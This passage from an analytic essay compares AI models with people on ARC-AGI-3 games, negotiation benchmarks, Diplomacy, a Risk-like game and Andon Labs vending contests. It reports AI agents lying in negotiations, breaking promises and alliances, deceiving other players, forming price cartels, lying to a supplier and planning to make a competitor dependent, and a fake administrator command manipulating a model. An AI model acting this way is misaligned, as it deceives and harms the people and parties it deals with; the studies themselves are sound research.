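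In June, ARC Prize explained Opus 4.8's higher score on the public games, 4.9%, by saying that they were easier than the semi-private ones. Its current testing policy describes them as harder and gives no reason for the change. Under the policy, a narrowing gap between the two sets is also a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked. ARC Prize hasn't reported a leak, and it requires developers not to keep the data.

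### Was the harness testing memory or reasoning?

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on simple games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders traced much of the problem to the harness. It kept the model's past moves and any short notes in its replies but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

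OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. The score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

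Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer as fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, but he ruled out harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark. The launch paper shows why he excluded them. With a harness that Duke University researchers had designed around three of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another.

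When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six settings for how much the model reasons:

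| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These figures suggest that the gap is mostly due to memory. Astra did much better at the lowest effort with its memory intact than at the highest effort with only its notes. If it had been unable to work out the games, keeping its earlier reasoning would not have helped so much.

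Reasoning effort still matters in the standard harness, where the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. A model that has lost its earlier conclusions can partly reconstruct them by reasoning more. Unexpectedly, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps it did more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness kept, but the foundation doesn't explain the result. The foundation also hasn't tested the two settings separately, so their separate contributions are unknown.

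The higher score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the real one. The people in San Francisco could remember their thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to start each move from a few written notes. The Provider Adapter also gave Astra no information about the games. The lower score is still useful because it measures how well a model can pass on what it has learned through notes alone, which Astra did only fairly well.

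### How Astra played

Astra's notes were unusually compact. It listed the objects, their positions, the rules it had found and the moves still to make, in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. In the standard harness, Astra could use its earlier thinking in later moves only through notes like these, so when it did well there, the notes probably helped it choose its moves.

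The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the combat rules and another for guards on patrol. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, these programs formed a world model in the sense used in the first section, and Astra could test a plan on it before using up a move.

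Other researchers had tried the same idea in the spring. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote a program to model each game. It succeeded on some games and failed almost completely on others, possibly because it settled too early on a wrong model and kept building on it. To succeed, the agent had to both write a program and notice when it was wrong.

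With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won, which was true of trial-and-error agents but not of Astra.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Astra had no time limit between moves, and running it on the whole set cost thousands of dollars, while people had about 20 minutes per game. People were also paid $5 per solved game, which encouraged them to play fast and gave them little reason to save moves. But the median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. Given the size of its lead, Astra probably does learn these games in fewer moves than most people, but the result doesn't show that it needs less thought.

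### Most models still can't do it

Small and open-weight models mostly still score at the level the leading models reached in the spring. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%. Size doesn't fully explain the low scores, since xAI's Grok 4.7 reached only 10.05% in September.

A model that does well on the static puzzles may still do badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% and 72.44% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. The games may require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as deciding what to try next, or Anthropic may have trained its model more on interactive tasks. Differences in how the models keep track of a long game could also explain part of the gap.

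### What the games leave out

In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single observation can be enough to establish a rule. By contrast, a shopkeeper who cuts a price and sells more that day can't be sure that the price was the reason. The goal of each game is hidden but never changes, and the player can tell when they have reached it because the game moves on to the next level. The guards in tu93 follow fixed patterns, so the player can't bargain with them. The foundation describes the games as closed-ended and does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

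Commercial games are richer in some of these respects. According to OpenAI, by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people dozens of hours, using only what was visible on the screen. It had also beaten Slay the Spire, a card game with random draws, where a good plan can fail and the player has to keep revising it. Pokémon FireRed is more than 20 years old, and the model's training data certainly included guides to it. But Slay the Spire 2 came out after Sol's training data ends, and Sol beat one of its randomised daily challenges.

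These were public demonstrations that didn't count failed attempts or include a group of people playing under the same conditions. They are good evidence that a model can get through a long game involving chance, but they don't show how reliably it can do so or whether it learns such a game as quickly as a person would.

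## Do they strike bargains as good as those people strike?

Negotiating is less predictable than playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, where a player who has worked out the rules can rely on them until the end. The other side in a negotiation has its own plans and good reasons to hide them. Most researchers who compare AI models with people at negotiating score the deals using the method that business schools teach.

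### How to score a deal

Each side in a negotiation has a walk-away alternative, the best it can do if the talks fail. A good alternative gives a side power, which is why cleaner fish serve clients sooner if those clients can go elsewhere. The alternative determines a side's reservation price, the price at which it would be just as happy to walk away. If the seller's reservation price is below the buyer's, the prices in between make up the zone of possible agreement. The two sides' combined gain from a deal in that zone is the surplus, or "pie".

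Suppose a seller won't accept less than 80 and a buyer won't pay more than 100. The pie, or total gain they can split, is 20. At a price of 92, the seller gains 12 and the buyer gains 8, so the seller gets 12/20, or 60%, of the pie. In general, if a deal is worth *u* to one side and walking away is worth *b*, that side gains *u* − *b*. Its share is that gain divided by the sum of both sides' gains.

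When a negotiation covers more than one issue, the total value to both sides depends on the deal, as the salary example in the first section showed. Suppose a recruiter and a job candidate disagree about the start date and the office. Getting the date they prefer is worth 60 points to the recruiter, and getting the office they prefer is worth 20. For the candidate, the date is worth 20 points and the office 60. Each gets zero points if they walk away without a deal.

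| Deal | Recruiter | Candidate | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 30 + 10 = 40 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 80 |
| Recruiter's date, candidate's office | 60 + 0 = 60 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 120 |

Meeting halfway on every issue looks fair but wastes a third of the value the two sides could have gained together. To find the better deal, each side has to learn what the other cares about most. Negotiation therefore takes two skills, increasing the total value and getting a large share of it, and a negotiator can have one without the other.

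### Who gets the larger share?

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, February 2026) offers the most direct comparison with people. It used business-school teaching cases in 167 sessions with students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American university. In 23 sessions two students negotiated with each other, and in the other 144 a student negotiated with GPT-5 in a chat window. Each side had private instructions and a limited number of rounds to reach a deal.

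In the first case that students negotiated against GPT-5, the only issue was the price of a small property. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took 39.7%. GPT-5 averaged 62.4% with a harness that helped it plan and 58.1% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Its lead over the students was statistically significant with or without the harness.

However, GPT-5 always played the buyer, and no students played this case against each other. If the case favours buyers, a student in GPT-5's place might also have taken more than half. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 can compete with students in haggling over a price, but the 20-point gap may overstate its advantage.

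The second case was a job offer with seven issues, including salary, start date, location and holidays. Here the students played both roles and had just had coaching on this kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the pie against GPT-5 with its harness, but their lead was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for their share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so they could have been well ahead or somewhat behind. They also did this case at home, where they could have asked another AI model for help.

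These students had training but little practice. Only one of the 89 in the property case reported professional negotiating experience, although 25 didn't answer the question. So the comparison is with well-taught beginners, and an experienced union negotiator or property dealer might do much better.

### Who finds the better trades?

Zhu and colleagues used a third case, a six-issue negotiation about hiring a consultant, to measure how much total value the two sides could create. The highest possible total counts as 100%, and the 23 student pairs averaged 87.4%. Each of 13 models played the case 20 times against a copy of itself, both with and without the harness. The harness had the model keep a private record of the offers and of what the other side seemed to want, and then plan its next message in writing.

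| Negotiators | Average pie without harness | Average pie with harness |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87.4% | |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| o4-mini-high | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

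Without the harness, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the five models ranked below it did significantly worse. With the harness, no model did significantly worse than the students. The harness's instructions included advice to give way on issues that matter little to one's own side and a lot to the other. The students had learned the same thing in their course, so some of the weaker models may have done worse without the harness more because they lacked this advice than because they couldn't follow it.

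The averages leave out negotiations that ended without a valid deal, and the harness made those more common for some models. Grok 3 reached a valid deal in 19 of 20 attempts without the harness and 15 of 20 with it. If failures count as zero, the harness lowers Grok 3's average from about 81% to 72%, even though it improved the deals Grok 3 did reach. Claude Opus 4.5's average still rises, from 76% to 90%.

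A model that negotiates with a copy of itself also has an unusually predictable partner, so a good total may be a poor guide to how it would do with anyone else. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, found a clear case of this. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, without talking. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90, swapping it for a green one made the first 30 cents better off and the second 40. Players kept their gains from one of their two games as a bonus.

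GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, then played the same games among themselves. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but the people and the models bargained differently. People mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips, and other players often refused. The models tended to offer more chips than they would get back, sometimes at a loss, and the other models usually accepted. The models also traded chips away early and then lacked them when a better offer came.

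Generosity doesn't reduce a group's total, because what one player gives away another receives. But a generous player would probably end up with much less against a tougher opponent. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in one group, so they couldn't test this. GPT-5's performance in the property case suggests that newer models aren't always so generous.

The best player in the chip game was a program written for it, which outperformed both people and language models. The program inferred what chips were worth to the other players from the offers they accepted and refused. It asked for more than it gave and was often rejected, but still reached 74% to 80% of the possible gain. People and language models both missed much of the gain available to them, although the game was simple enough for a specialised program to play well.

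### Deals that come late or lose money

In most of these tests, a deal in the last round is worth as much as a deal in the first. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) made a deal worth less to each side with every round. They ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models over a supply contract. The seller made a product for 30 a unit, the buyer resold it for 60, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. If a side keeps 90% of the value per round, a deal in round three is worth 81% (0.9²) of what it would have been worth in round one.

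Liang and Xu compared the models with a theoretical benchmark, which is how two perfectly rational players would bargain. In the main set of negotiations, each of nine models played against a copy of itself:

| | Models | Theoretical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible value, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
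| Share of possible value after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models found good deals but took too long to reach them. The most capable models' deals were worth 98.9% of the possible value, compared with 91.0% for the cheapest models, but took more rounds. After subtracting the value lost to delay, both groups' deals were worth about 65%.

A real firm wouldn't lose a third of a contract this way, since a round of messages between two models takes seconds. The test measures whether models act on a loss described in their instructions, and they did so only partly. Negotiations lasted 3.39 rounds on average when both sides kept 90% of the value per round, and still lasted 2.63 when the buyer kept only 40%. The study had no human players, and people aren't perfectly rational either, so the gap between 66% and 96% doesn't show how models compare with people.

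Some models also accepted deals that were worse than no deal. The cheapest model from each of the three companies in the study did so in 19.2% of negotiations on average, against their instructions. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best. Nearly all these deals came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that don't reason before they answer.

The business-school cases showed a similar divide. After each multi-issue deal, Zhu and colleagues asked the models to work out how much it was worth to them. GPT-5.2 was right every time, GPT-5 99.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 5.4% of the time. Yet GPT-4.1 still took 48% of the value being split when it played other models. A negotiator can apparently get close to an even split without being able to add up its own score, perhaps by haggling over each item separately.

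Many models found it harder to recognise that no deal was possible. As a screening test, Zhu and colleagues used a case in which a buyer wants to redevelop a historic house and the owner will sell only if it stays a home for ever. Of 232 models, 149 walked away in all six attempts. The other 83 failed to walk away at least once and were dropped from the study. The 13 models in the final comparison had all passed this test, so a model picked at random would probably do worse.

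### First offers and false claims

An opening offer can pull the final price towards it even if it gives no information about what the item is worth, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models from 2025 were still prone to it. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations, and the researchers expressed the first offer and the final price as positions between the two sides' limits. The correlation between them was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher first offer always led to a higher price.

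Part of that correlation may come from the measurement. The limits changed from game to game, so if the seller always opened at 50 and the price always ended near 50, their positions relative to the limits would still move together. The opening offers are better evidence of a bias. The seller's costs varied between 20 and 40, but the models' first offers clustered on a few round numbers, especially 50, which suggests that cost had little influence on the asking price.

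*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it changed the opening offer directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, paid about $445 on average for a camera when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the model made the first offer. The paper also reports a mistake that few people would make. As a buyer, GPT-4o mini offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480 and bought the camera.

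Anchoring affects people too. The two studies show that better reasoning hasn't removed the bias from models, but they don't show that models have more of it than people, because neither study included human negotiators.

The models also lied. Zhu and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts of games between models, together with each side's private instructions, and count false statements of fact. Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 34, GPT-5 23 and Grok 4 11. In one job negotiation, Gemini 3 Pro told the candidate that the company's lawyers prohibited a temporary posting, although its instructions allowed one.

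The count of lies also includes ordinary bluffs, such as "That's truly my max" from a buyer who could pay more. Many people would say the same when buying a car, and the researchers counted lies only in games between models, so the figures don't show that models are less honest than people. One extra lie per message was associated with only about three percentage points more of the pie.

### Agents that trade for real people

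Unlike these studies, which all used imaginary goods, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude trade real ones. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

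Those 186 deals all came from a market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals it never carried out. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

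People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They saw the results of all four markets before answering, but they had ended up with different things in each market, so the prices were hard to compare.

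Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Ríos and colleagues also found that some models regularly beat others, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller.

But a more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 got more than the smaller GPT-5 mini as either buyer or seller, which fits the Claude results. The pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the best models at increasing a deal's total value, but when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27% of that value. Someone choosing an AI negotiator would therefore learn little from its scores on other tests.

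Project Deal doesn't show whether the employees would have got better prices themselves, because none of them did their own haggling. They were colleagues who had volunteered, and the market gave them little reason to cheat. The agents bargained only with other Claude agents, whereas Claude's office shop lost money partly because customers talked it into discounts.

### When nobody has written down what each side wants

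In the business-school cases, the instructions give each side a list of issues and the value of every outcome. Under those conditions, GPT-5 negotiates about as well as trained students, and probably better when price is the only issue. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of December 2026 may well be stronger.

Outside the classroom, people rarely know their own preferences so exactly. A job candidate may think salary matters most until the recruiter describes the team, and may then accept less money for a role that wasn't on the list. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to put numbers on what they want, and that some refuse to trade certain things, such as safety, for money. A model that excels at maximising a given score could therefore still negotiate a bad deal for someone whose preferences the score doesn't capture.

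Even in simple purchases, people want more than a low price. Oh and colleagues showed 180 people pairs of negotiations and asked which had gone better for the buyer. A score that counted both profit and whether the buyer got the product they wanted predicted their answers better than profit alone. When the researchers explained this score to the models and had them estimate the seller's costs, most models scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.46 to 1.78 on single products. But a simple rule that raised the buyer's offer in equal steps scored 1.86 with the same model, though it closed only 67% of the deals.

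Project Deal came closest to a negotiation with unstated preferences, because the agents learned about their owners only from a short interview. One agent judged its owner's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. A human friend shopping for him would probably have asked whether he needed another, but the experiment didn't let the agents check with their owners.

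The tests also leave out most of what happens between people who will meet again. In the business-school cases, the two sides exchange a few rounds of text and never deal with each other again, so a bluff has no later consequences. There are only two parties, so nobody can change sides as players do in the board game Diplomacy. A supplier who invents a legal obstacle to get a better price this year may lose the customer next year, and none of these scores would include that loss.

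## Can they handle rivals, alliances and promises that do not bind?

When more than two parties negotiate, each has to decide whom to deal with as well as what to offer. Suppose three equally strong players are fighting for territory. Any two can ally against the third, but as the third gets weaker, each ally becomes the other's main threat. A promise that one ally made sincerely may later go against its interests, and the other has to anticipate this.

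Game theorists call promises that do not bind "cheap talk", because making them requires no sacrifice and nobody enforces them. Cheap talk can still change what people do. For example, two allies who both gain from attacking on the same day only need to agree on the day. But either may have secretly made a different agreement with the victim, so a good player has to keep track of what each of the others wants, knows and expects.

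Chess and Go programs became so strong partly by playing against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this method can lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. It doesn't work as reliably when players have to cooperate. Two programs that learned to drive only with each other might both settle on the left side of the road, which would be unsafe in France, where people drive on the right.

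### How Cicero played Diplomacy

The best-known test of these skills is the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs and then all give their orders at the same time. An army can support another player's attack, so players have good reason to seek allies, but they can't force those allies to keep their promises.

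Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, describe how they joined a language model to a separate planning engine. The language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and learned the game's style of talk from about 40,000 human games. Cicero chose its moves and messages in four steps:

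1. The planning engine predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and their conversations with Cicero.
2. It chose the moves that would work best for Cicero if those predictions were right.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves and the moves that Cicero wanted the other player to make.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

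To predict a player's moves, the engine combined what people usually do with what would benefit that player. It repeatedly updated its predictions, giving each possible move a weight of

τ × e^(Q/λ),

where τ is the chance that a person would make the move after such a conversation, Q is how much the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose England has promised to retreat, and people in that position retreat 80% of the time and attack 20%. If attacking is worth 1.4λ more to England, its weight rises by a factor of about four (e^1.4). The two weights are then about equal, so the engine would consider an attack as likely as a retreat. Cicero therefore didn't have to decide whether England's message was a lie, because the calculation already included the temptation to break the promise.

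Bakhtin and colleagues show how Cicero, playing France, responded to different replies when it offered England a truce. If England agreed, Cicero withdrew its fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. If England said it couldn't trust France, Cicero attacked. If England agreed but also asked France to vacate two territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies where they were.

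Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues thought this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and that slower games with more detailed negotiations would be harder.

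### How much did Cicero's negotiating help?

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won mainly because its strategy was better, not because it communicated well. Cicero's design makes this plausible, since the system accounted for how a conversation would affect the current turn's moves but not how it would affect the relationship later in the game.

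But Cicero needed more than good tactics. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that a self-taught program could be superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy and still do badly against several people, even when nobody could talk, because it didn't play as human allies expected. So Cicero had to predict people well, whether or not it was good at persuading them. Testing a version that sent no messages in the same league would have shown more directly how much Cicero's messages contributed.

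### What general models do without special training

Cicero was built only for Diplomacy, but Duffy and colleagues had general language models, most of them from 2025, play the game without any extra training. They used a harness that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, but 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid. No people took part, so the scores don't show how the models compare with Cicero or human players.

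One result suggests that alliances can hold a strong player back. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same when players could talk, but o3 did significantly better when they couldn't. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect this made it less likely to take their territory.

The models often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out promises in eight games for each of four models and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. All four models broke promises to join an attack or support another army 60% to 78% of the time, but mostly kept promises to stay neutral.

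This could be shrewd, because staying neutral sacrifices little, while helping someone uses up an army's turn. But some of the betrayals counted may have been mistakes, since supporting an attack requires exactly the right order and these models often got orders wrong.

In another experiment, Mistral-Small, a small model, was clearly easier to trick than to persuade. It ran every player except Turkey, and all of them regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of talks to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy hardly ever worked. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time. The experiment didn't try these tactics on any other model.

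In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had three models write replies at 1,000 points in real human games. Another model labelled the tactics in each message, such as discussing moves, apologising or building rapport. The models used a substantially different mix of tactics from people and were especially poor at matching how people reassure others and share personal thoughts. Further training on messages from successful human players narrowed the gap.

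In the human games, players who used these tactics more also tended to gain more supply centres. That doesn't prove the tactics helped, since players who are doing well may have more to discuss. Li and colleagues tested only small models (8 to 24 billion parameters) and never had them play a game, so we don't know whether sounding more human would have helped them win.

### People and models on the same map

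The most useful comparison with people comes from a simpler game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game based on Risk, with four players and only 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions and sees only the territories next to their own. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can also place troops on someone else's territory, so they can give an ally real help.

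O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games. In 82 of them, one person played against three AI agents. The 40 people who took part were students and staff from the researchers' university. Agents then played without people from the same 82 starting positions. The agents ran on six models, from GPT-4.1 Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
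| Accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Promises of troops to others, per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Different opponents negotiated with | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

People won nearly twice as often as the average agent and about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. They bargained harder and rarely promised troops. They clearly made more counter-offers than Gemini, but the evidence that they made more than the average agent falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People were less reliable partners than Gemini, but their difference from the average agent could easily be due to chance.

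Gemini kept more of its agreements than people did, but its private reasoning showed that it sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations. A player can mislead others without breaking an agreement. O'Neill and colleagues couldn't measure deception in people because they had no record of what people were thinking. In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green and persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted Blue's troops, then attacked Blue and won on turn 17.

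They then changed the agents' instructions, partly to make them play more like people, and tested them from 162 starting positions:

| Change to the agent | Games won | Effect on its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | No deals |
| Told to deal with one partner | 16.7% | Kept 77.0% of agreements, up from 70.6% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% | Accepted 51.5% of offers outright, down from 68.5% |
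| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | Got almost twice as many promises of troops per deal |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Deceived in 83.0% of negotiations, up from 21.1% |

Agents told to deceive did best, but their lead over agents that bargained harder was only about three games in 162. An agent could therefore do almost as well by accepting the first offer less readily. The opponents were all other models, which tend to accept offers easily. People might have been harder to deceive, and they would probably have remembered the deception in the next game.

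These gains show that the agents could play better than they did by default. Developers train models to be helpful, and a helpful player gives away troops. But the researchers found the better strategies by studying the games and wrote them into the instructions. An agent that adapted well on its own would have noticed during play that it was giving more than it received.

### A price agreement among vending machines

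In July 2026, Andon Labs held a contest in the competitive version of its vending-machine simulation. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines on the same busy street in San Francisco for a simulated year and could email each other. They knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model each rival was.

All three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight (Сизов, 2026, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*). Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol, because undercutting was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalise Opus, but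 the management never intervened.

Opus broke 11 truces over the whole contest, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts would be more informative alongside the number of truces each model made, since a model that makes more truces has more to break.

Opus broke agreements but still finished behind Sol. TechFeed reported final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Vending Times reported $11,182 for Opus, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that this was its average when it ran a machine alone. Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over the six games, while Opus paid $8.54.

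### Strategy, or just following instructions?

The models' task was to make more money than their rivals, so breaking a price agreement might simply be what the instructions called for. Whether it is also good strategy depends on what happens next. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them, and customers always choose the cheapest:

| Situation | Profit per bottle | Sol's daily profit |
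|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges $2.15 | $0.65 | 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 |
| Only Sol charges $2.14 | $0.64 | 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 |
| Everyone charges $2.14 | $0.64 | 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 |
| A price war pushes everyone down to $1.60 | $0.10 | 30 × $0.10 = $3.00 |

Sol gains $38.10 on the day it cheats. If the others only match its price, it loses 30 cents a day afterwards, so cheating was well worth it. If they start a price war, it loses $16.50 a day compared with the original agreement, which wipes out the gain within three days. A good strategist would therefore have tried to predict how Opus and Kimi would react. Sol's price cut could have come from such a calculation, or from the much simpler rule of always charging one cent less than the others.

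The instruction to make money can't fully explain the collusion, because other models with the same goal behaved differently. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its contest games. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Its rivals in that contest, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than previous Claude models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

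Differences in training are the most likely explanation, although the models also faced different rivals. Opus 5.5 avoided cartels but still lied to a prospective supplier, claiming that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price.

Some of the models' plans went beyond undercutting. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. The goal of making money does not specify such a plan, which requires some idea of the competitor's position and how it would change.

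To tell whether a model is acting strategically or following instructions, researchers could give it the same goal against rivals who forgive a broken agreement and rivals who respond with a price war. A model that adapts should cheat the forgiving rivals more often. Researchers could also keep the rivals the same and tell the model to make money honestly.

### What the games show about modelling other minds

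Language models can take advantage of what another player doesn't know. Yellow's plan worked only because Blue didn't know their goals conflicted, and Yellow's recorded reasoning shows that it hid the conflict on purpose. Models are also approaching human performance against varied opponents, at least on a small map where Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as university students and staff.

It is less clear how detailed a picture the models form of another player, or how long it lasts. Cicero had a separate program that predicted each opponent's moves, so researchers could inspect its predictions. A general model's beliefs about its rivals are spread through its network and its written reasoning, and none of these experiments altered one of those beliefs to see whether the model's moves changed. Anthropic says that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, but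 still have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

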